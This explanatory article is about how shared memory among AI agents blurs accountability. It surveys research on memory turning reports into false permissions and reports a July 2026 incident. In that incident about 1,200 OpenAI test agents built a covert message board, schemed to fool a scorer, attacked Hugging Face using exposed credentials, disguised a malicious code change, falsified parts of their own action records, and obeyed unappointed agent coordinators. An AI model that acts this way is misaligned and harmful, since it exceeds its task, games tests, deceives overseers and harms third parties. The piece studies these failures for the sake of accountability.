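# Shared memory among AI agents and the problem of diffused responsibility

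## What is shared memory among AI agents, and what does accountability require?

An AI agent is a computer system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools, for example to run code, search files, send messages or change records. Organisations that run several agents on one task often give them a shared memory, which is a store of information that every agent can read and write to. This keeps the agents from repeating each other's work, but it also means that one agent may act on something another wrote, perhaps days earlier and for a different purpose. If the action does harm, somebody has to find out where the information came from and who must answer for the result.

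### An ordinary deployment

*An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes an exercise at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. Ten engineers in its Barcelona office directed AI coding agents to build an airline operations system, the software a flight control centre uses to decide which flights to cancel and which crews to replace when something goes wrong. The airline was simulated, and the team had a working system in four days.

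Each agent in Barcelona was a separate session with its own piece of the work. An instance is a running copy of a model, and many instances of one model can run at once as separate agents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and gets its authority from. In Barcelona the nearest principal was the engineer who started the session, and the engineer in turn acted for Thoughtworks. Many deployments also have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. The Barcelona engineers did most of this themselves by pointing each session at a section of a common specification. The central agent in *Blackboard Multi-Agent Systems for Information Discovery in Data Science* is closer to an orchestrator, since it posts requests for information on a shared board for subordinate agents.

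The agents kept written plans in the same repository as the code. The engineers told them to continually save their changes and fetch everyone else's in order to catch build failures early. As a side effect, every agent could see the others' plans. One agent was writing the component that checks whether a recovery plan breaks any constraint, while another was writing the search for recovery plans, which depends on that check. When one agent marked a line of a written plan as in progress, the other left that line alone. When the first agent finished, the second found notes on how the work had gone and continued from there.

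Nobody designed this. The engineers noticed it, began to exploit it, and partly lost it when they made the updates less frequent to reduce the load on their build system. Edwards-Alexander doubts he could reliably prompt agents to do it again. The lack of design matters for accountability because a shared memory that arises as a by-product has no owner who decided what agents may write there or how far other agents may rely on it.

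### Four things called shared memory

Developers use the word "memory" loosely. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, lists conversation histories, instruction files, searchable archives and saved workflows among the things called memory, and warns that they fail in different ways. Four arrangements matter when several agents are at work.

**Copied context.** A model's context is the text it works from when producing its next output. One agent can give another a copy or summary of its context. Strictly speaking, the two share nothing after the handover, because each has its own version and a correction to one does not reach the other. AAIF points out that a mistaken conclusion can also survive in a summary after the material behind it has been dropped.

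In **a common database or file store**, several agents read and change a single copy. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version in which agents access the memory as ordinary files. Several agents can use one store with different scopes, where a scope is the set of agents or people allowed to read or change an entry. The service also keeps audit logs.

Shared memory can serve as a **message board**, where agents communicate by posting entries for other agents to find. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) presents a system in which agents have no separate memories and communicate only through the board. A language model acts as the control unit, reading the board and selecting which agents act next. The agents include a critic, which points out errors in the messages, and a conflict-resolver, which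 looks for contradictions.

A family, hospital ward or office may share one assistant and its memory, so something one person told it can shape its answer to another. AAIF reports on GateMem, a test that Ren and colleagues built from 91 episodes with several parties in medical, office, educational and household settings. It measures whether a memory remains useful, respects access limits and forgets on request. No approach they evaluated did well on all three. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) proposes the reverse arrangement, a system layer through which many agents read and add to one common record about a single user.

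Real systems cross these lines. The Barcelona repository began as a file store and became a message board without anyone changing the software.

### The blackboard systems of the 1970s

The idea of specialists working on one common record dates from the 1970s, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program that recognised spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. By September 1976 it interpreted 90 per cent of test sentences correctly, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

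As Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, speech is noisy and every step from sound to meaning can go wrong, so they divided the work among independent programs called knowledge sources. One guessed syllables from segments of sound, another guessed words from syllables, and others assembled and checked phrases. The programs communicated through a shared database called the blackboard. Each program posted its guesses, or "hypotheses", there with a rating of their credibility. A new entry could trigger any program whose conditions it met. For instance, a syllable triggered the program that proposed words. Later programs could confirm a guess, lower its rating or build on it, until some set of hypotheses accounted for the whole sentence well enough.

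In *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving*, Erman and Lesser (1975) required the programs, or knowledge sources, to be anonymous to one another. No program had information about which others existed or how many, and it could use a piece of information without any indication of which program had supplied it. The researchers wanted to add, replace and test programs without rewriting the rest. This seems to have worked, as Erman and Lesser (1978) report in *Hearsay-II* that the board's uniform structure let the team develop and debug an almost entirely new set of programs in six months.

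In the 1975 design, the standard fields of an entry held the hypothesis's name and level, its ratings, the amount of computation already spent on it, and its links to the hypotheses that supported it. A time field gave the position of a sound within the utterance, not when the entry was written. No standard field identified the program that wrote the entry, though programs could add their own fields and the links preserved the chain of inference. The programs didn't need to know which of them had made each hypothesis, but a person can work this out from the worked example that Erman and colleagues published, which gives the step at which each hypothesis arose and the program that ran at each step.

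This did little harm in Hearsay-II, because all the programs served one research group and one purpose, and the worst outcome was a misheard question. Today's agents may work for different principals and can delete files or send money, so an arrangement that was convenient in 1975 now carries a risk its inventors had no reason to consider.

Designers still have good reasons to want shared memory. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), early systems built on language models gave each agent a private memory and had the agents exchange messages. This led to duplicated work, fragmented context and heavy communication, which grew worse with larger teams and longer tasks. Shared stores gave the agents a lasting basis for planning and for handing over roles. Pooling many agents' memories can also reveal what no single agent could find. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed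 Agents*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes a scheduled process called "dreaming" that searches the sessions and memories of many agents for recurring mistakes and preferences common to a team. According to the survey, unrestricted sharing also has drawbacks: clutter, agents competing to write, and no control of access by role or permission.

### Undifferentiated shared memory

That last deficiency is part of a wider problem, undifferentiated memory. A shared memory is undifferentiated when its entries do not record their author, principal, authority, intended readers and time. Suppose an agent at an airline finds this entry in a shared memory: "The March passenger records can be deleted." The table shows what each field would add.

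| Field | What it would tell the agent that reads the entry |
|---|---|
| Author | Whether the line comes from the agent that checked the records, from a member of staff, or from an agent that was guessing |
| Principal | On whose behalf the author wrote it: the airline's records office, say, or an outside contractor |
| Authority | Whether the line is a permission, an observation or a suggestion, and whether the principal had the power to permit deletion at all |
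| Readers | Whether the author meant it for an agent with the power to delete, or only for colleagues planning storage |
| Time | When the author wrote it, and whether a later decision has replaced it |

The technical literature covers much of this list under other names. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit and colleagues (2026) distinguish scope (who may read an entry), time (which version is current), provenance (where it came from) and propagation (how it moves from agent to agent). In tests of their own service, MemClaw, they could fully reconstruct the provenance of entries wherever they measured it. This is only one system, tested by its builders, but the result suggests that keeping these fields is feasible.

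Authority is harder to establish, because an author's name does not show what the author was entitled to permit. AAIF gives the example of coding agents that keep notes in files. A convention that the project's maintainers approved has a different status from something an agent inferred, but if both are in one file and neither is labeled, the inference can be mistaken for a rule. Similarly, a web page is a source and an agent's note about it is a memory, and neither becomes an instruction merely by being stored.

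Few real systems lack all five fields. The Barcelona repository is a mixed case, since its source control attaches a name and a time to every change. But the name may be the engineer's account name rather than the agent's, and it doesn't show what the entry authorises. A log outside the memory can also fill gaps afterwards. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an append-only log, which the system can add to but not overwrite, containing every model call, tool call and result of a session. An investigator can use such a log to reconstruct the run, but it doesn't help an agent about to act on a bare entry unless the agent can consult it first. A memory can therefore be undifferentiated for its readers even when its operator has a fairly complete record.

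### What accountability requires

"Who is responsible?" can mean four different things. In a hypothetical case that goes beyond anything that happened in Barcelona, one agent marks an unfinished safety check as finished. A second agent builds on the entry, an airline buys the software, and a crew flies beyond its legal hours.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the outcome. Both agents contributed, and so did the engineer who skipped a review and the airline that installed the product. Being a cause does not imply being at fault, since even bad weather can be a cause.

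Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or credit. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, which they trace to Aristotle. Under the control condition, the person must have been able to act otherwise, or at least influence what happened. Under the knowledge condition, the person must have known what they were doing and what was likely to follow, or must have been at fault for not knowing. So an engineer who chose not to look at the plans cannot excuse herself simply by saying she had not seen them.

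Legal liability concerns whom a court may punish or order to pay. It does not always depend on blame. Many legal systems make employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and some hold producers liable for defective goods without proof of carelessness.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026), an opinion piece, compares an agent to a dog that bites, where the fault lies with the owner for failing to prevent it. The comparison works best when the owner is easy to identify. When agents share a memory, it is unclear which owner is responsible, and many owners may each have contributed to the harm.

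Accountability therefore requires attribution, meaning a way to trace an outcome to the agent that brought it about and from that agent to its principal. The principal must have had enough power over the agent to correct or stop it, since otherwise an explanation of the outcome leads to no change. And somebody, whether a client, a regulator or a court, must be entitled to demand that explanation and attach consequences to it.

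An investigator needs two of the missing fields, author and time, to establish causes. Two others, principal and authority, show who had control and how far the permission went. The intended readers, together with a record of who read an entry and when, help determine whether a principal meets the knowledge condition. A principal whose agents received a warning on Monday is in a different position from one whose agents never had access to it. Without these fields, each party may be able to say truthfully that it did not control the entry or did not know of it.

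### In what sense many agents "act as one"

People often speak of a set of agents as though it were a single actor. They may have any of four facts in mind, which do not always occur together.

The agents may share weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Instances with the same weights have the same tendencies, so a flaw in one is likely to appear in all of them. But two instances in separate sessions can know nothing about each other's work, and the knowledge condition depends on what each instance knows.

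Shared memory can connect even quite different systems. The programs of Hearsay-II had little in common except the blackboard, their shared memory. Agents connected this way can continue one another's work and pass on one another's errors, even if no single agent has all the information.

Agents have a common goal when they are working towards the same thing, as the Barcelona agents were in building one airline system. Agents can share a goal without coordinating, as rival bidders for one contract do, and agents with different tasks can coordinate closely over a shared component. If a principal set the goal for all the agents, responsibility can be traced to that principal. It is less clear who is responsible when the goal emerged among the agents themselves, and philosophers disagree about whether a group with such a goal can itself be an agent that deserves blame.

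Agents have a single public identity when outsiders see them as one. A bank's customers deal with "the assistant", whichever of a thousand instances answers, and they can hold the bank to what the assistant tells them without knowing which instance it was. A single identity can help accountability, provided that a real organisation stands behind the name. Without a name, a victim may not know whom to hold responsible. SecureWorld recounts that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible.

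## How can a shared memory hide who is responsible?

Hugging Face could not name its attacker at first because the agents came from outside. It can be just as hard to tell who is responsible inside a single firm, even when every agent has a known owner and follows its instructions reasonably well.

### An invented example: the $40,000 shipment

In this invented example, a wholesaler of kitchen equipment uses three agents that read from and write to one shared memory. A restaurant chain with an overdue invoice has just ordered ovens worth $40,000. The wholesaler's credit manager has left a note in that memory: "Credit limit $50,000. Ship new orders once the overdue invoice clears."

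On Monday the customer emails the sales agent, which writes "Customer promises to pay overdue invoice by Friday" so that the sales team can forecast its income. That night a summariser, which shortens the store so that the other agents have less to read, merges the two entries into "Customer cleared, limit $50,000" and deletes the originals. The shipping agent is instructed to release orders for cleared customers within their limit, so on Tuesday it releases the ovens. The customer then defaults on both bills.

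| Party | What it had to go on before the shipment | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Sales agent | The customer's promise | Its own entry |
| Summariser | Both entries, but no bank records | The wording of the merged line |
| Shipping agent | The merged line and the order | The release of the ovens |
| Sales manager | The promise, and the customer's history of paying late | The sales agent's instructions |
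| Credit manager | The overdue invoice | The condition for shipping, but not how the summariser worded it |
| IT manager | How the summariser worked, but nothing about this customer | Whether the store kept the original entries |
| Warehouse manager | The rule that cleared customers get their orders | Whether the shipping agent had to check for payment |

Blame usually requires both knowledge and control, and no one here had both. The shipping agent and the warehouse manager could have held the ovens on Tuesday, but they had no sign that the payment was only a promise. The sales manager knew about the promise but had no say over shipping. The credit manager had set the right condition and had no reason to think it had vanished.

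That does not excuse the managers who set up the system. The IT manager chose a summariser that deletes its sources, and the warehouse manager accepted one word as proof of payment. Both could have foreseen some trouble, if not this loss. The wholesaler needs to know what to fix, even if an outsider might not care which agent was at fault, since all three act for the wholesaler. If a logistics contractor ran the shipping agent, the two firms would be arguing over $40,000 with one line of text as their main evidence.

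### Lost authors and lost origins

The problem began when the sales agent wrote its entry without naming itself as the author, so readers could not tell that the entry came from an agent whose only evidence was a customer's email.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a real case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them there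 wasn't one. A label showing that Claude Sonnet had made the file, and from what evidence, would have distinguished it from a genuine export.

Summarising can remove the signs that a claim was only a casual remark, as well as its author's name. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) compared mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to extract facts from conversations, with a simple store that keeps each remark word for word. When a user casually mentioned that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator, both products recorded this as plain fact, in all five phrasings Kwon tried. The word-for-word store kept the original remark.

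The change of wording matters because it affects how other agents act. Kwon gave five models the same false claim about Alice in different forms and asked them to decide on requests for access. When the claim was stated flatly, they granted 81 per cent of the requests, and every grant was unauthorised. Attributing the claim to a user made a large difference for only one model, and a forged reference to the "system of record" made no difference. Adding "probably" reduced the rate to between 0 and 40 per cent, depending on the model. In the wholesaler's store, "promises" served the same purpose as "probably", but the summariser removed it.

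Even when the memory store kept the casual remark word for word, four of the five models still granted access. The word "reportedly" had no more effect on four of the models than a flat statement did. Kwon's scenarios are constructed, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

### How a report becomes a permission

Nobody with the authority to approve the shipment had done so. One entry in the shared memory only reported the customer's promise, and the credit manager's note set a condition that the customer had not met. Yet the shipping agent treated a line in the memory as approval.

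*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, offers a way to describe what changed. It assesses each stored item by its authority (what permits it to influence an action), its scope, its provenance, whether anyone can revise it, whether its effects can be undone, and its "actionability". An item's actionability is whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. "Customer promises to pay" is evidence, but a shipping agent can take "customer cleared" as the result of applying a policy.

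The survey also proposes five rules for stored information. As information moves through a system, neither its authority nor the group allowed to use it should grow. Deletions should extend to derived copies, records of where information came from should be kept, and operators should be able to trace what they have to undo. The wholesaler's memory store broke at least two of these rules. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on such systems and found that researchers had focused more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, which may be one reason products lack these safeguards.

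In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) measured how often memory creates a permission that nobody gave. Their test has the same two stages as the example. One model, the writer, turns a company's messages into a memory. Another, the executor, sees only that memory and a request. A hidden ledger records what the company really authorised.

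In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, and later limits this to lunches. A purchasing record, which cannot authorise anything, then lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The writer adds reception refreshments to the stored permission, and the executor orders $6,000 of them.

Cerruti and colleagues tested seven writers and two executors on purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. When writers saw the whole history at once and produced structured records, the executors carried out 0.8 per cent of the unauthorised requests on average. When writers updated the memory piece by piece, as a long-running system would, the average was 27.7 per cent. Once the memory contained a false permission, the executors acted on it in 99.0 per cent of trials. When the researchers replaced that memory with a correct one and repeated the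 same requests, the executors took an unauthorised action in 1 of 390 trials.

The shipping agent is the obvious one to blame because it released the ovens, but replacing it with another agent would probably have changed nothing. The cases are synthetic, and a language model helped to write them, so the percentages may not apply to real firms.

Even an agent's own log can become a permission. When Cerruti and colleagues fed the executors' logged decisions back to the writers, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only those log entries, compared with 4 in a control with neutral messages. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points. The greater harm was that the executors carried out fewer legitimate requests.

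A missing entry can have the same effect as a false one. After Monday night, the wholesaler's store had no line stating that the invoice was unpaid, and the shipping agent, which had no instruction to look for one, took the missing entry as permission. In tests by Cerruti and colleagues, a writer sometimes failed to save a message withdrawing a permission, so the old permission stayed in force. This was the main source of error in the cybersecurity cases. They also cite a February 2026 news report about an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The instruction was lost when the system compressed the agent's context, and the agent deleted over two hundred messages that it was only supposed to review.

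Kwon tested what happens when nobody mentions that a fact has changed. In some conversations, Alice really had been an administrator and someone later mentioned that she no longer was. Both memory products updated their records, and the agent granted none of the 16 requests made with each product. In other conversations, she had lost the role but nobody mentioned it. The agent then granted 69 per cent of requests with one product and 75 per cent with the other. Nobody had lied to the agent, and nothing in the stored fact showed that it was out of date.

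### One person's information in another person's task

The sales agent wrote its entry for a forecast. An optimistic entry does little harm in a forecast, which can allow for customers who break their promises. The warehouse used the same entry for a decision that sales had no power to make.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested what happens when information passes from one user to another through shared memory. They ran GPT-4o as an agent that queries hospital databases and stores its past solutions for reuse, and as an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace where all users share one conversation history. They wrote 34 harmless conventions, such as a user's remark that "last year" means the past twelve months. They then gave the agent tasks from other users to whom the convention did not apply, choosing only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the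 convention.

When the convention was in the shared memory, results got worse in 57 to 71 per cent of runs, depending on the dataset. In one Slack case, a user accepted that the general channel was for official announcements only. Another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the busiest channel, which was the general one, but the agent posted it in a channel with half the reach. The researchers picked conventions and tasks that could clash, so these rates do not show how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

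It is hard to blame either user. The first said something true of their own work, and the second did not know the convention existed and may not even notice the error. In one of the hospital datasets, 98 per cent of the failures were confident wrong answers, with no error message to prompt anyone to look for a cause.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewriting entries before storage to remove anything specific to one user. In Slack this cut the rate from 57 to 6 per cent. In the hospital databases it fell only from 60 to 41 per cent and from 71 to 33 per cent, because the stored program code still contained the conventions after the text describing them had been removed.

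Borrowing information is riskier when the information is a password. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users into one store. For 84.7 per cent of the apps that agents needed, a search of the store returned somebody else's login. When the notes stated the logins as facts about the current user, DeepSeek Flash used another person's login in 3 of 60 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30. When the researchers reworded the notes as the user's own records and showed only the top search result, DeepSeek Flash did so in at least 34 of 60 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19 of 30.

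Misuse was even more common in a stress test in which the researchers removed the user's own login for one app and presented another person's login as the user's. Each of seven models used that login in at least 28 of 35 runs. Adding the owner's name to the sentence in otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Putting the name in a tag at the end of the line helped some models much less. When the researchers replaced the owner's name with a wrong one, much of the misuse returned.

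This seems to conflict with Kwon's finding that attribution hardly mattered. A likely explanation is that a model can compare an owner's name with the person making the request, but has nothing to compare when it knows only that "a user" made a claim about Alice. If so, adding an author to every entry will prevent harm only where the reader can tell whether that author had the right to decide.

### Actors that look alike in the records

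In one run by So and colleagues, an agent bought a pair of earbuds with another user's saved card, and the official check counted the task as a success. A shop that looked only at the account would conclude that the card's owner had made the purchase, so an investigator who relies on credentials can identify the wrong person.

They can also point to nobody in particular. Suppose the wholesaler's auditors look up who released the ovens and find the account name "orders", which all three agents use. The log shows the time of the release but not which agent was responsible for it. Reid and colleagues treat finding that agent as one problem, causal attribution, and finding the party that authorised its action as another, principal attribution. Principal attribution fails when investigators know which agent was at fault but cannot connect it to an accountable principal, and Reid and colleagues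 describe three ways this can happen:

- **Shared credentials.** The agent acts through an account that several principals share or that is linked to none, as with "orders".
- **Multi-user agents.** One agent serves several principals, and the organisation does not record which of them it was serving on each task. If the summariser works for both the sales and credit departments, nobody may be able to establish for whom it merged the entries.
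- **An identity-infrastructure gap.** The organisation's identity system does not properly link agents to accountable principals. The summariser might have an account of its own, for example, without any record of the manager who answers for it.

According to Reid and colleagues, organisations can already close these gaps with mature standards that tie each agent to a named owner. With those standards, the wholesaler would know who ran each agent, but it would still be unclear whether the IT manager, who ran the summariser, should answer for a credit decision.

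### Diffusion, laundering and lost records

Part of the problem is a **loss of records**. If the wholesaler had a complete log, including the deleted entries, who wrote them and every step the agents took, the auditors could see on Wednesday morning that the summariser had turned a promise into a clearance. Without the log, they might never learn this.

The log would not have stopped the shipment, because the shipping agent saw only the merged line. A customer with an obvious interest in getting the ovens had made a claim, and after it passed through an intermediary it looked like the firm's own judgement. This is **laundering**, and it can happen without anyone intending it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* uses the word for false permissions, while *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) applies "memory laundering" to stored information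 that agents reuse after a summary has transformed it. Laundering can still be convenient, since a sales manager who wants orders to go out has little reason to complain about a summariser that makes customers look safer than they are.

Laundering can happen even when the sources are still attached. Cerruti and colleagues tried a filter that kept a stored permission only if every source it cited was valid and came from someone entitled to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent. Some false permissions survived because a record can cite the right approver and still misstate what they approved. The filter also removed many genuine permissions, and the share of legitimate requests that the executors carried out fell from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent.

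Responsibility could still be diffused even if the records were complete and every line had kept its original meaning. Suppose the shipping agent had read "promises to pay", but its instructions did not cover promises. Sales might assume that the credit department would check for payment, the credit department might assume that the warehouse would, and the warehouse might assume that any order in its queue had already been cleared. All of them would know the facts, but none would have the job of acting on them. Reid and colleagues describe a related difficulty, "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions lead to harm and no single step is decisive. Better logging would not help identify a decisive step, because there isn't one. The wholesaler would have to decide in advance who confirms payment.

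### Is one common record easier to audit?

Shared memory arguably makes responsibility easier to find. If ten agents each keep a private memory, an investigator has to collect and reconcile ten partial accounts. Reid and colleagues list this scattering of information as the risk factor behind failures of causal attribution, since no single record is complete. If the wholesaler's agents had exchanged private messages, the promise and the credit condition might have been recorded in different places, and an auditor would have needed to know where to look.

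The argument depends on the store keeping its original entries. Kwon points out that a developer who inspects a summarised memory cannot see that a claim began as hearsay, so the wholesaler's auditors could read every line of the store and find nothing wrong. When Cerruti and colleagues discarded the memory after every three batches of messages and rebuilt it from the full history, the average rate of unauthorised actions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 per cent, and legitimate actions rose slightly. Rebuilding required up to three times as much input for the writer, and the benefit could fade quickly. In a smaller purchasing test, the rate was 2.5 per cent when the memory was rebuilt after the last misleading messages, but 48.1 per cent when the writer made two further updates after rebuilding.

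The names in the record also have to be reliable. An agent may write "approved by the credit manager" when this is false, and both Kwon's forged authority and the false owners in the study by So and colleagues show that models readily act on such claims. So and colleagues recommend taking the owner from the authenticated session in which the agent made the entry. The record must also cover what agents read and did. Otherwise the auditors could show that "customer cleared" was in the store on Tuesday, but not that the shipping agent relied on it.

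A shared memory also makes agents more likely to make the same mistake. Cerruti and colleagues gave the same memories to both of their executors, which then made the same decision at least 98 per cent of the time. Agents with separate memories might have disagreed, which would give someone a reason to investigate. An outside source can also expose a mistake. When Kwon let three models compare the false claim about Alice with a reliable staff directory, the models made no wrong grants. For the wholesaler, that source would be its bank account.

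None of this requires agents to share everything they read. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on MemLeak, a study in which Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between simulated users to searches of a pooled store. Dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner and checking ownership before use could each block that route. An organisation can apply such limits to its agents and still give its auditors one complete log. The wholesaler's auditors could then see both the sales forecast and the credit condition, while the shipping agent would see only the condition and the bank's confirmation of payment.

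## What happened when 1,200 OpenAI agents shared one message board?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once to test how well its models could break into computer systems. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not planned the message board, and the agents' tasks did not include attacking Hugging Face.

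Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### How the board began

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that it got in. Some of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't allow a break-in. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

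On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed other agents fetching packages from the same store. It posted a short request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages, and by the end of 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. Agents usually put a name in each message, often taken from their task, but the store didn't check these names. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841.

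Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They thought this was useless, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed a scorer would read their transcripts, the step-by-step records of their actions, and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed with the flags they already had. But the founder told a later agent that the scorer was strict, and until the attack on Hugging Face began, most activity on the board went into trying to fool it.

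The attack grew out of this work. Agents hoped Hugging Face held data that would show how the scorer worked. The table lists the main steps, as Wijk and colleagues reconstructed them.

| Time (UTC) | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and raised it on the board, after which some agents began looking for login credentials |
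| 10 July, about 09:40 | 38148c | Found working credentials that were exposed on the internet, and posted them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c | Got a Hugging Face server to disclose data it should have kept private |
| 11 July, early morning | CURRENT | Repeated this and posted a version that others could use |
| 11 July, early morning | MARB051 | Posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack |
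| 11 July, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | Ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems, and became one of the attack's coordinators |

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. OpenAI found that agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

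Several of these steps were decisive, and investigators can name the agent behind each, so this is not the "diffuse causation" that Reid and colleagues describe. But no agent carried out the whole attack, and each could start from something another had posted.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use about $400,000 worth of its models for free. They agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all their evidence dates from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

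They had a copy of the board and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. On their second visit they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They checked 15 messages about the attack and could link only three to an agent. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of transcripts for the third visit. Using the same copy of the board, they could then link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent, and 93 of them to the exact action that produced the message.

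Those records have gaps, most of them small. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, apparently as small tests.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents. These "analysis agents" ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 per cent of the attacking agents had used. The other attacking agents had used an internal research model. The analysis agents produced over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators checked what they could, but they cannot rule out further errors or even deliberate deception.

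One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless description. The analysis agent that wrote up the incident failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it replied that the first write-up may, if anything, have overstated the concern, because the agent that proposed the change had approval from the message board and might also have had the code owner's approval.

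Approval from the board meant approval from other agents on it, none of whom had the authority to approve a change to Hugging Face's code. This is the laundering described in the previous section, but here it affected the review of what had happened. The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent meant to mislead them. An automated reviewer may simply adopt the standards of the agents whose records it reads, which makes it a poor judge of whether they had permission.

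### A coordinator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It appears in the published account as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began dividing the work among other agents.

While it was active, this agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate its share at about 20 per cent on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. These percentages are rough because they compare assignments counted in two different ways. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that came from it, directly or through other agents.

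That is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but most assignments came from elsewhere. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, but it was not a main coordinator. Removing it would probably have slowed the schemes against the scorer, but there is less reason to think that would have prevented the attack.

One agent acted as an orchestrator, though no principal had given it that role. It seems to have been able to do so because of its budget, the notes it had inherited and other agents' willingness to do what it asked. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This may explain why they treated requests from unknown agents as instructions, but the investigators did not test this explanation.

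PHASEONE[big] often assigned agents to recruit volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own task. One agent promised to take part in such an experiment. It wrote in its reasoning that the coordinator assumed it was willing and "We should obey collective." It then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and it appears to have given in. Although the agent referred to a collective, the published exchange shows only individual agents making requests of it.

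### Silence as permission

The agents developed their own rules for managing shared files and tools. An "owner" looked after a file or a piece of work. Agents used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. Another agent had a copy, but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It checked how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the agent. However, the file was part of a scheme to cheat on the test.

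In a case with higher stakes, an agent announced that it would go ahead with a proposal unless another agent vetoed it within about 40 seconds. No veto came, so it proceeded. To object, another agent would have had to read the board, understand the proposal and reply in that time. The agent had no way to tell whether the others agreed or none of them had seen the message.

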